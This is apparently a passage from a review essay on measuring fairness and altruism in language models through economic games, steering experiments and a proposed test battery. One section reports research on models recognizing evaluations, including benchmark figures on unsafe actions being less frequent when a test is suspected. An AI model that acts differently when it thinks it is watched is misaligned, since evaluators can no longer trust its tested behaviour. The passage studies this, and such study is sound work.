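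The estimates recovered the broad differences between personas well. Across the personas, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public-good game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the preference tests. In the dilemmas, estimates of a averaged 0.05 when the intended value was 0 and 0.93 when it was 1. Finer distinctions mostly disappeared. Estimates of m averaged 0.47 for personas with an intended value of one third and 0.48 for those with an intended value of one half. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the estimate of e was 0.98 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

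They then used the parameters fitted in one dilemma, unchanged, to predict choices in another, and compared the results with predictions that assumed the model pursued its persona's goals almost perfectly. The transferred parameters predicted the right action at least as often in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk game. They were slightly less accurate when Qwen's parameters were transferred to the common-pool game and when Muse's were transferred from that game to the public-good game. The transferred parameters also gave higher probabilities to the choices the models actually made, but this is a less demanding test because the assumption of near-perfect play gives almost no probability to any mistake.

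The personas make this result less relevant to an ordinary model's preferences. A model told to care only about others in each of three games will probably act generously in all of them, so parameters fitted in one will predict its play in the next. The transfer may therefore show mainly that the models follow instructions consistently. Instruction-following may not fully explain it, though, because estimates of q in one dilemma generally matched those in another more closely than they matched the instructions, so some departures from the instructions recurred across games. For the models without a persona, the parameter a was also consistent, staying near zero in all three dilemmas, but that suggests self-interest and would not have predicted their even-handed answers in the preference tests.

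Hedegaard and colleagues found that Danes' measured preferences predicted what they did in other games, while Blanco and colleagues found only weak links for individuals. In these language models, by contrast, choices in one dilemma predict choices in the others fairly well, but tests designed for people predict them poorly. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and each persona, so these predictions might not hold under the changes in wording that altered other models' offers.

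### Answering as the evaluator would like

A model may recognize that it is being tested and choose the answer it expects the evaluator to want, just as a player in the dictator game may want to look fair to the experimenter.

Models are quite good at recognizing tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, models rated the evaluation as more test-like roughly 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested otherwise.

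How often models suggest, unprompted, that they may be in a test varies widely. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes hazardous robot-control tasks, the visible reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19 percent of single-reply episodes and 6 percent of episodes in which the model controlled the robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its own tasks. Both counts probably miss cases, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of test awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and said the model did not always verbalize it. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 verbalized such awareness significantly more than earlier models.

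Whether recognising a test changes behaviour is less clear. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others, and the two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. This doesn't establish that suspicion caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous request might both arouse suspicion and lead to a refusal. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. Li and colleagues cite better causal evidence from experiments that changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activations associated with test awareness.

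These results concern safety, not the division of money. The clearest sign of test awareness in an allocation task comes from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in one of the ultimatum games. The reasoning included the possibility that the experiment was checking whether participants follow the advice in the instructions, in which case the expected answer might be 1 rupee out of 20. It also included the possibility that the user wanted a human answer, which might be 5, 8 or 10, and it leaned towards 5 in the end. This is one of two transcripts chosen as illustrations, so it can't show how often such reasoning occurs or whether it changes the average offer.

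A wish to please the evaluator doesn't predict any particular offer, because the evaluator might want fairness, realistic human behaviour or the textbook solution, and the model has to infer which. The same motive could produce an equal split or an offer of one rupee. This makes the explanation hard to refute, like the claim that people give to protect their self-image.

Test awareness might also explain the gap that Abels and colleagues found, if models recognized the published preference tests more easily than the dilemmas and gave answers that people approve of. The lower offers in Cook and colleagues' disguised games are consistent with this explanation, but they are equally consistent with models following a norm about when sharing is appropriate.

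## Whether a motive is more than a pattern of choices

Suppose researchers could predict how an agent would divide money in any game. Some economists think there would then be nothing left to learn about the agent's preferences, because a preference is only a summary of choices. Others think the agent's motive would still be an open question, because a motive is whatever produces the choices. If the agent is a language model, researchers can look for the motive inside the model and change what they find.

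### Preference as a summary of choices

The view that a preference is only a summary of choices is usually traced to Samuelson's early work, and Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) boldly defended it in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject this view, which they call behaviourism, and find three claims in it: that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and that economists should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function, without modelling the processes behind them. They call the opposing view, that preferences are real mental states, mentalism.

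An agent who dislikes inequality and one who follows a rule of equal earnings can make the same choice in every allocation task. A mentalist would say that they have different motives, while a behaviourist would say that they have the same preference and that economists have no further question to ask.

The best argument for behaviourism is that economics and psychology study different things. A comment published by Econlib (2006) gives the analogy that a study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers. If "she prefers the equal split" only means that she chooses it over the alternatives, no brain scan could show that the statement is false. But the comment objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making the separation true by definition. Economists can define "preference" as they like, but someone who asks why a dictator gave half is asking about a cause, which the definition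 doesn't provide.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) makes a more cautious case for the theory. If economists treat the decision process as a black box, they can apply one theory to agents who decide in very different ways, without waiting for psychologists to agree on how people decide. This is an advantage with language models, because a researcher can fit a utility function to a model's splits without first settling whether the model has a mind. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) replies that mentalists can have the same advantage if they define a mental state by what it does and leave open what it is made of.

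### Why choices need beliefs

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes two diners. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but thinks Vesuvio is closed. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and thinks both are open. Both men go to Bella Napoli, although their preferences are opposite. An observer who knew their beliefs could infer their preferences from their choices, but she would need to know their preferences to infer their beliefs from those choices.

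Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists cannot avoid referring to subjective states and should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks game theory shows this especially clearly. In the ultimatum game, for example, an equal offer reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the proposer expects the responder to accept.

Thoma accepts part of this argument. She allows a limited mentalism, in which economists describe options as the person choosing believes them to be, but she still treats the preference itself as a pattern of choice. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would make poor predictions about what she will choose to eat next.

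Behaviourists also have trouble with explanation. If a preference for equal splits is just the pattern of choosing them, then "she split equally because she prefers equal splits" means that she split equally because she split equally. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few patterns. A utility function that fits fifty of a student's choices explains them in this sense. But it doesn't show what would have to change in the student for her to choose differently, which is much of what people want to know when they ask about her motive.

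### Sympathy and commitment

Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that choices may not reveal preferences. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose each follows a rule against letting the other down, so neither confesses. An observer who infers preferences from choices would conclude that each prisoner prefers this outcome to going free at the other's expense. But each may prefer to go free and refuse to act on that preference.

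Sen (1977) complained in *Rational Fools* that economists expect one ranking of options to describe a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions would be "a bit of a fool".

In the same essay, Sen distinguished two reasons for acting for others, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's situation affects one's own welfare, as when someone feels sick knowing that others are being tortured. In commitment, a person acts for others even though she expects a different choice would leave her better off. A dictator could split equally for either reason.

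Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. He says the small one, and the second boy points out that he got it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. But his anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, while wanting the large one.

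The same test applies to equal splits. Suppose a computer takes over the decision and awards the dictator the whole sum. A dictator who would have split out of sympathy, or because unequal payoffs bother her, should be sorry. One who would have split from a sense of duty may be pleased. Behaviourists can reply that this difference would also show up in choices, such as whether she would pay to let the computer decide. They may be right, but someone would think to offer her that choice only after distinguishing the two motives.

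The distinction is harder to apply to a language model because it depends on whether the agent ends up better or worse off, and researchers have no accepted way to tell whether anything benefits or harms a language model.

### Evidence and what it is evidence for

Dietrich and List accept that economists mostly have choices as evidence, but deny that economic theories must therefore be about choices. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, yet their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason for the evidence to stay fixed. Microscopes let biologists see what earlier ones could only guess at, and economists can likewise use what people say or measurements of their brains.

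One argument for treating motives as more than patterns of choices is that scientists normally accept that the things their best theories refer to, such as electrons, exist unless they have reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic choice refer to states that play the role of preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally treat such states as real.

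This argument supports the claim that a dictator has some motive, but it can't show which one. It gives us reason to believe in what the best theory refers to, but the dispute over equal splits is about which theory is best. The Fehr–Schmidt model refers to a dislike of inequality, and Krupka and Weber's model refers to a concern for appropriateness.

Dietrich and List are more helpful on what to do when theories fit the observed choices equally well. They use another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there is also a large and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or she may want the other guests to think well of her. The dictators who became less generous when they could also take money raise the same difficulty. Dietrich and List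 argue that explanations that fit the same choices can still really differ, because they imply different honest answers to questions and different choices in situations not yet observed. They would look for both kinds of evidence.

### Motives as dispositions

Guala rejects both positions. He argues that a preference is a disposition, like the solubility of salt. Calling salt soluble means that it has properties that make it dissolve in water, without specifying what they are. Similarly, someone with a preference has properties that, given her beliefs, make her choose in a certain way in certain circumstances. She has the preference even if those circumstances never arise, just as salt is soluble even if it stays in the jar.

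The properties underlying a preference, which Guala calls its causal basis, can vary while the preference stays the same. He imagines that Tony, who once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza, later refuses pepperoni three times, first because his stomach turns, then because he remembers the illness and decides against it, and finally out of habit. Tony has the same preference each time. A committee can have preferences too, and their cause may be a voting rule rather than anything psychological. For Guala, preferences explain choices, and explaining the preferences is a separate task.

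Beck discusses another of Thoma's examples, in which someone drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An observer who saw her only on ordinary days could fit a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. That function would match every choice observed so far but wrongly predict that she would drink coffee before an important meeting. Similarly, an observer can't distinguish the altruist from the follower of the half-the-units rule by their choices as long as every recipient starts with nothing.

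This view answers most clearly whether anything is left to identify once choices are predicted. If the predictions cover only the kinds of situation already observed, a great deal is left. If they cover every possible situation, including ones where the agent learns new facts or can hand over the decision, only the causal basis of the choices is left. Identifying that basis is still useful, because nobody can observe every situation, and knowing how an agent decides helps predict its choices in new ones.

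### Changing a model's giving from the inside

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. As the model reads a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a long list of numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret, because the model tends to mix several concepts together in them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum:

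h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of numbers, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. The network is sparse because only a few features are active at a time, which often makes them easier to interpret. The autoencoders for this model have more than eight million features in total.

To find what inside the model is involved in giving, Zhang and colleagues asked it to divide $100 with another player and answer with a single whole number. One prompt called the model "a generous decision maker", and another, otherwise identical, called it "a selfish decision maker". The model gave an average of 49.1 percent under the generous prompt, 22.1 percent under the selfish one, and 46.4 percent when the prompt included neither word.

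They then took the difference between the model's internal states at the end of the two prompts,

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish),

and gave each feature a score, δ · d, which is far from zero when the feature's direction lines up with that difference. They repeated this for eight more pairs of prompts with other sums, synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", or slightly different wording. In each layer, they shortlisted up to 1,000 active features per pair, and kept only those that made the shortlist for all nine pairs with scores of the same sign. The 2,048 features with the largest average scores, ignoring sign, became the candidates.

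A feature might differ between the prompts without affecting the gift, so Zhang and colleagues ran the generous prompt but replaced the candidate features' activity with their values from the selfish prompt, a method called activation patching. The average gift fell from 49.1 to 30.5 percent, about two thirds of the way to the selfish prompt's result.

Almost all of this effect came from 655 of the features, which Zhang and colleagues had sorted into two halves by the kind of question that activated them. Patching the half associated with multi-step reasoning lowered the gift by 10.3 points. Patching the half associated with quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, lowered it by 1.0 point, only slightly more than the 0.5 points from patching a random set of other candidates. Patching both halves lowered it by 18.8 points, far more than the sum of the two separate effects,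 so the features evidently work in combination.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the 655 features into a steering vector, a direction they could add to or subtract from the model's internal state. With no persona in the prompt, adding the vector concentrated the model's gifts on half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The vector also worked in games that hadn't been used to select it. In a trust game, the model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with the vector added and 2.8 percent with it subtracted. Steering barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so the vector does not simply raise every number the model produces. Cook and colleagues also shifted their models' offers with steering vectors.

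These experiments are very good evidence that the features can cause giving, because the prompt stayed the same while the gift changed. The reasons models state for their offers are much weaker evidence, since they are sometimes wrong about the game. But the experiments don't show that the features explain the 46.4 percent the model gives without intervention. A drug might make people more generous without acting on whatever usually makes them give. A more direct test would be to switch off the features under the prompt without a persona and see whether the near-equal split disappears.

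### What the features might represent

Zhang and colleagues describe their subject as altruism, but the prompts used to select the features do not isolate altruism. A model told to be generous might put more weight on the other player's payoff, but it might instead aim for equal payoffs, follow a norm of giving half, or do whatever is usually associated with the word "generous" in text. Each of these would make it give more than a model told to be selfish, so features for any of them could be selected. Using synonyms rules out features tied to one word, but not features for obeying an instruction to be nice.

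The generous prompt produced an average gift of almost exactly half, so the comparison was between splitting equally and keeping more. Some of the features may be closer to an answer than to a reason for it. Zhang and colleagues checked which words each feature makes more likely and found that one in layer 23 promoted "split" and "50", and one in layer 28 promoted "zero". Patching features linked to such strategies changed the gifts a lot, while patching features linked to emotions had almost no effect.

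The ultimatum game provides the best evidence against altruism. Adding the vector raised the lowest offer the model accepted as a responder. An altruist should accept any positive offer, and a responder trying to be generous would presumably accept less. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a stronger dislike of being behind raises the lowest acceptable offer. A norm of equal division or a simple pull towards the number 50 would also raise it.

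The trust game is less informative. The money sent triples, so sending $25 of $100 leaves both players with $75 if the receiver starts with nothing and returns nothing. The steered model sent far more than that, which seems to count against a pure wish for equal payoffs, but a sender may also send more because they expect the receiver to return some of the money.

Zhang and colleagues also steered the model in dictator games where the other player received more or less than a dollar for each dollar given up. These games could help tell the motives apart, because the motives would lead to very different gifts out of $100.

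| Dollars received per dollar given up | Gift that equalizes payoffs | Gift under a half-the-money rule, or with utility ln x + ln y | Gift that maximizes the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 100 |

The paper reports that adding the vector made the model more generous at multipliers of both 0.25 and 4, with similar results at others, but it does not give the average gifts, which makes the result hard to interpret. If the unsteered model gave $10 at a multiplier of 4, an increase could bring the payoffs closer together. If it already gave $30, an increase would make them less equal and be evidence against equality-seeking. Even gifts of exactly $50 at every multiplier would not distinguish between an altruist with utility ln x + ln y, a rule of giving half the money, and a pull towards the number 50.

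Researchers could use different prompts to select more specific features. One prompt in each pair could tell the model to make both payoffs equal, and the other could tell it to give half of its money. Equal payoffs require a gift of $80 at a multiplier of 0.25 and $20 at a multiplier of 4, while half is $50 at both. If researchers kept only features whose scores had the same sign at both multipliers, as Zhang and colleagues did across their nine pairs, they would tend to discard features that merely push the gift up or down. They could then add the resulting vector under a prompt with neither instruction. If the vector represented a concern for equality, gifts should move towards $80 at a multiplier of 0.25 and towards $20 at a multiplier of 4.

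Those features would still come from instructions, and a model might use different ones when the prompt doesn't assign it a motive. Researchers could avoid this with prompts that give no instruction and differ only in how much money the recipient already has. Suppose they find features that track the recipient's wealth and, in a prompt with a poor recipient, replace the values of those features with the values from a prompt with a rich one. If the model then gives less, its giving depends on the recipient's wealth, which a rule of giving half would not predict. Altruism and inequity aversion would both predict a smaller gift, however, so this test would not distinguish between them.

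## A battery of games that could separate the motives

A game battery is a set of games that a researcher gives to the same agent, chosen so that rival motives would lead to different patterns of choice. A game that separates only two motives can still be useful if other games separate the rest.

Suppose an agent divides ten tokens between itself and another player, and each token is worth 1 unit to whoever gets it. The agent knows someone is watching and has seen a log in which earlier players always equalized payoffs. The five agents below all keep 5 tokens and give away 5.

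- The altruist has utility ln x + ln y, where x is its own payoff and y the other player's.
- The inequity-averse agent has Fehr–Schmidt utility with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6.
- The rule follower passes on half of its tokens. When a task has no tokens, it takes as much money as it can.
- The image-seeker wants money but also values looking fair at 15 units. Its audience considers a division fair if the other player gets at least as much as the chooser.
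- The imitator does what most players in the log did.

A sixth agent wants only money. It keeps all ten tokens here, but may share them when the other player can refuse.

### Checking that the payoff counts

The battery starts with a choice that affects only the agent, such as 10 units or 5 units for itself, which is the kind of check that Johnson and Obradovich used. All six agents take the 10. If a real agent often takes the 5, we can learn little from its later gifts about what it would give up for others.

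This test assumes that an agent that picks the larger payoff wants it. A language model might just pick the larger number, which a researcher can check by offering it a choice between 10 pence and 5 pounds.

### Prices, and being ahead or behind

Next, the agent divides 40 tokens, each worth 1 unit to the agent if it keeps the token or 3 units to the other player if it passes it on. The altruist and the rule follower each pass 20 tokens, which leaves them with 20 units and gives the other player 60. The inequity-averse agent, the image-seeker and the imitator each pass 10, so both players get 30. The agent that wants only money keeps all 40.

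In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai used this kind of test on ChatGPT. In an earlier experiment, ChatGPT-3.5 had tended to give away half of its money, which was interpreted as fairness. Dodivers and Rafai repeated the experiment but multiplied the donations by various factors, to separate altruism and inequality aversion from a tendency to give the obvious answer. The test works only if the agent understands the conversion, so it helps to ask it what each player would receive before asking it to choose.

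Budgets like these reveal little about how an agent reacts to being behind. Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, proposed the equality-equivalence test, which covers being behind and being ahead. The chooser makes ten choices between 10 for each player and an unequal division. In five of the unequal divisions, the chooser is behind, with 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 to the other player's 13. In the other five, the chooser is ahead, with the same payoffs to the other player's 7. Someone who wants money for herself should switch from the equal division to the unequal one at most once as her own payoff rises, so each set of five choices also tests whether she cares about her own payoff.

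When behind, the altruist accepts even 8 for itself and 13 for the other player over 10 each, because 8 × 13 is more than 10 × 10. The inequity-averse agent chooses the equal division until its own payoff from the unequal one reaches 12. When ahead, both always choose the equal division. The image-seeker switches to the unequal division at 11 when behind and never switches when ahead. Someone who cares only about the smaller payoff makes the same choices, so this test can't separate the two motives, though hiding the choice can.

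Kerschbamer's test doesn't require a formula for utility. It assumes that the chooser has a consistent ranking of payoff pairs, wants more for herself, and prefers both players to have more when their payoffs are equal. It also assumes that whether she likes, dislikes or ignores gains to the other player depends only on who is ahead. She can have any of these three attitudes when ahead and any of them when behind, which makes nine types. Someone who thinks it fair to have 20 percent more than others but not 30 percent more fits none of them.

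Of 96 students who made the choices, four switched inconsistently. Among the other 92, the choices of 66 percent were consistent with altruism, 24 percent with inequality aversion and 49 percent with selfishness. These groups overlap because the payoffs changed in steps of one euro, so a student who would pay up to about 33 cents to change the other player's payoff by a euro could make the same choices as a selfish student. About 95 percent were at least as well disposed towards the other player when ahead as when behind.

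An agent with the rule "pick the equal option" would look extremely averse to inequality in this test. Fehr and Charness raise a related concern, that offering the equal division in every choice might make people think more about equality. They cite a study by Krawczyk and Lee in which the results held when the reference division was unequal. Testing a language model with both kinds of reference division would show whether it only picks the option with matching numbers.

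Psychologists have a similar measure of social value orientation, which is the weight a person puts on her own and other people's outcomes. In the slider version, which Ryan Murphy and two colleagues introduced in 2011, she chooses one point on each of six lines of payoff pairs. On one line, for example, she takes between 50 and 100 and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. Her score is the angle

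arctan[(average payoff to the other − 50) / (average payoff to herself − 50)].

Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible scores about 61 degrees, a selfish person between about −8 and 8, and someone who always maximizes their lead over the other person about −16. But the angle is poor at separating a preference for equality from a preference for a larger total payoff. Someone who always makes the payoffs as equal as possible scores about 37.5, while someone who always maximizes the total can score anything from 37.1 to 52.9. Nine extra lines, each passing through an equal division, separate these two motives. The equalizer chooses the equal division, while the total-maximizer chooses one end of the line wherever the total varies.

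*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* finds that the slider gives more stable results on retesting than two older measures but classifies random answers unevenly. Someone who chose the middle of all six lines would score about 22.6 degrees, just above the 22.45-degree boundary between "individualist" and "prosocial", so she would count as prosocial even if she had ignored the payoffs.

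The most distinctive prediction of inequity aversion is that an agent will give up money to make someone else worse off. The battery tests this by letting the agent accept 10 units for itself and 130 for the other player, or refuse and leave both with nothing. The inequity-averse agent refuses, and so does the imitator if the people in its log equalized payoffs. The other four accept. A refusal is evidence of inequity aversion only if the agent is neither confused nor spiteful. A confused agent might also refuse 50 units for each player, and a spiteful one would pay to lower the other player's payoff even when it was already ahead.

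Refusals may be rare among people. Fehr and Charness report that some of Fisman and colleagues' budgets let students lower one player's payoff without raising the other's, and no student ever did.

### Other recipients, vetoes and audiences

The agent now divides ten tokens between two strangers and gets nothing itself. The rule follower and the imitator give each stranger 5, and so does the altruist if it has the same kind of concern for both. The image-seeker also splits the tokens equally if its audience cares about fairness between strangers. The inequity-averse agent is indifferent between the possible splits, because it's behind both strangers and moving a token from one to the other widens one gap by as much as it narrows the other. An equal split suggests impartiality, but it isn't evidence for the Fehr–Schmidt model.

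In a variant where one stranger already has 4 units, the altruist gives that stranger 3 and the other 7, while the rule follower still gives 5 to each. However, when an agent has nothing to lose, small details can decide its choice. In Chen's experiments, the effect of a bare group label in this kind of task varied by 3 to 5 points across four wordings of the same prompt. Researchers should therefore also run a version in which the agent can keep some of the tokens.

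To test for strategic giving, the researcher compares the ten-token dictator game with an ultimatum game. The researcher announces in advance that any offer below 2 will fail, and so knows what the agent expects the responder to accept. The agent that wants only money raises its offer from 0 to 2, while the other five still offer 5. The announced minimum could also affect the norm by suggesting to the agent that 2 is a decent offer.

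Next, the agent faces the 40-token budget again, but is told that nobody will see its choice. The image-seeker now keeps everything, and the others choose as before. The test works only if the agent believes the choice is secret. To make secrecy credible, Kerschbamer had students draw secret ID numbers, choose on paper, and collect their money from the next day onwards from someone who didn't know what it was for. A language model can't check a promise of secrecy, and the experimenter will read its answer. An unchanged choice is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no image concern, and no evidence about self-image.

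In another version of the ten-token game, a third party gives the other player 4 units whatever the agent does. The altruist, the inequity-averse agent, the image-seeker and the imitator then give 3 tokens instead of 5, while the rule follower and a warm-glow giver with utility ln x + ln g, where g is its own gift, still give 5. The researcher can separate these two by giving the agent 6 extra units that it can't share, in which case the warm-glow giver gives 8 of its ten tokens and the rule follower still gives 5. Both versions work only if the agent takes the extra units into account, which it might not do if the prompt mentions them only in passing.

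### Changing the description or the log

The researcher now presents the 40-token budget as a list of money payoffs, such as 40 and 0, 30 and 30, and 20 and 60. The rule follower has no tokens to halve, so it takes 40 and leaves 0. If its rule were to split whatever units the task uses equally, it would choose 30 and 30. The other agents choose the same payoffs as before. The researcher should shuffle the list, because 20 and 60 would fall in the middle of an ordered one, and an agent that always picks the middle option would look like the altruist. The researcher should also avoid labels such as "generous" and "fair".

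Finally, the agent sees a log in which earlier players kept 38 of the 40 tokens and passed on 2. The imitator does the same and leaves the other player with 6 units. The remaining agents don't change their choices if their standards are fixed, but real agents' standards may shift. Someone who shares only when others do would keep more, and so would an image-seeker if the earlier players' selfishness made a small gift look respectable.

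The log should show how earlier players treated other people rather than the agent, because otherwise the agent might be reciprocating. The recipient should also be someone new. Chen found that when agents could not see group labels, nearly all of their apparent group loyalty disappeared once the candidates had unfamiliar names, because the agents had been recognizing individuals. Chen's scripted histories varied which group the players favoured but not how much they kept, so this test would need a new script.

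The table collects the predictions. Where it gives two numbers, the agent's own payoff comes first, except in the game with two strangers.

| Test | Altruist | Inequity-averse | Rule follower | Image-seeker | Imitator | Money only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 5 for itself alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 tokens worth 1 kept, 3 passed | 20 and 60 | 30 and 30 | 20 and 60 | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 40 and 0 |
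| 10 and 10, or 9 and 13 | 9 and 13 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| 10 and 10, or 12 and 7 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 12 and 7 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 12 and 7 |
| 10 and 130, or nothing for both | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Ten tokens between two strangers | 5 and 5 | Indifferent | 5 and 5 | Depends on audience | 5 and 5 | Indifferent |
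| Ten tokens, offers below 2 fail | Offers 5 | Offers 5 | Offers 5 | Offers 5 | Offers 5 | Offers 2 |
| 40 tokens, nobody watching | No change | No change | No change | 40 and 0 | No change | No change |
| Ten tokens, other player gets 4 anyway | Gives 3 | Gives 3 | Gives 5 | Gives 3 | Gives 3 | Gives 0 |
| 40-token budget as a list of payoffs | No change | No change | 40 and 0 | No change | No change | No change |
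| Log of players who passed 2 of 40 tokens | No change | No change | No change | No change | 38 and 6 | No change |

### Reading the pattern

The altruist ranks allocations by the product of the two payoffs, so on the 40-token budget it prefers 20 and 60 (1,200) to 30 and 30 (900). The inequity-averse agent subtracts the gap between the payoffs from its own payoff, so it prefers 30 and 30, which it values at 30, to 20 and 60, which it values at 20 − 40, or −20. Offered 10 and 130 or nothing, it chooses nothing, because accepting is worth 10 − 120, or −110, and rejecting is worth 0.

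These two tests divide the five agents that share equally into three groups. The altruist and the rule follower pass 20 tokens and accept the offer. The inequity-averse agent and the imitator pass 10 and refuse it. The image-seeker passes 10 and accepts. Restating the budget in money then changes only the rule follower's choice, and the selfish log changes only the imitator's. Hiding the choice changes only what the image-seeker does, which confirms that it belongs in the third group. An agent that passes 20 tokens, accepts the offer and still picks 20 and 60 from the list of payoffs therefore matches only the altruist.

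Some patterns of choice match none of the six motives. An agent might choose 30 and 30, accept the offer of 10 and 130, and choose the same way when nobody is watching or when others are selfish. Someone who cares only about the smaller of the two payoffs would make these choices. A researcher who insisted on picking one of the six would get the motive wrong.

Real agents may have several motives at once. Suppose an agent has a β of 0.4 and values looking fair at 2 units. In private, keeping all ten units is worth 6 to it and an equal split is worth 5, so it keeps everything. In public, the equal split is worth 7, so it shares. The agent looks like a pure image-seeker because it shares only in public, but it wouldn't share there without its dislike of inequality, since keeping everything would then be worth 10 and the equal split still only 7.

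Varying the audience alone can also miss an image concern. An agent with a β of 0.6 that values looking fair at 6 units splits ten units equally whether or not anyone is watching, so the audience seems not to matter. If each unit it gives is worth only half a unit to the other player, the agent keeps everything in private but gives enough in public to equalize the payoffs. Varying both the audience and the value of each unit given therefore reveals the image concern.

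The strict rule follower is also a simplification. A less strict one might give half when a token is worth 1 unit and keep everything when a token is worth 100, so the battery should include some high-stakes games.

### Recording what the agent expects of others

Imitation depends on what an agent thinks others do, so it's useful to record predictions as well as choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) recorded both from 73 students in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. The students took turns choosing between two pairs of payoffs and predicting which pair another student would choose. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different choices. The other student never saw the prediction, and the predictor learned the choice afterwards.

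Stanley and colleagues then estimated how much weight people put on each player's payoff and on being behind or ahead, and how much weight they initially expected others to put on them. The table shows the averages.

| Weight on | In people's own choices | Expected of others |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| The other's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Avoiding being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Avoiding being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

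People seemed to expect others to mind having less than someone else but not having more, while their own choices showed roughly the reverse. A person's predictions about others are therefore a poor guide to her own motives, but they can help test for imitation. If seeing a log of others' selfish choices lowers an agent's prediction of what others will give but not its own gift, the agent probably isn't copying them.

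The estimates deserve some caution. The students played for points and received course credit instead of money, and about 11 percent of them seemed to prefer lower payoffs for themselves. Some may not have cared about the points, a problem that also arises with language models.

### Using the battery on language models

Each choice should take place in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may simply stay consistent with them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels and colleagues started a new conversation for each menu but had models answer all the rows of a choice list together, which makes it easy to switch between options only once. Kerschbamer mentions presenting the choices one at a time in random order, which would make consistency more informative.

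Repeating some questions also helps estimate how much of the variation is noise. Abels and colleagues ran 100 of their 500 scenarios in each game ten times and the others only once, so they could still cover many different situations.

Researchers should also use many wordings. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a dictator game with every whole-dollar pot from $5 to $15, and several equivalent instructions for each. Odd amounts are useful because a model can't give exactly half of $5 in whole dollars. The altruist is indifferent between giving $2 and $3, whereas the inequity-averse agent gives $2 because it would rather be ahead by a dollar than behind by one. In the same experiments, sadness increased giving in models that reason before answering and had less consistent effects in other models, so the wordings should have a neutral tone. Researchers should report the range across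 wordings as well as the average. Chen, for example, reports effects with a range of about 2 points in either direction.

Some of the games should also be unfamiliar to the model. Random payoffs, like those Stanley and colleagues used, make it harder for the model to recall a published answer, but it may still recognize the type of game. A new setting, such as Cook and colleagues' currency trade, hides the game better but can also change which norm applies. Using several unrelated settings would show whether a result depends on any one of them.

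The choices should have real consequences. Paying a real recipient is easy, but finding something the model would rather keep is hard. One option is to give the model a limited number of searches for a task and let it pass some to another agent. The model would then have a use for the searches it keeps, but it would be keeping them for whoever assigned the task, so a refusal to share might reflect loyalty to that person rather than self-interest.

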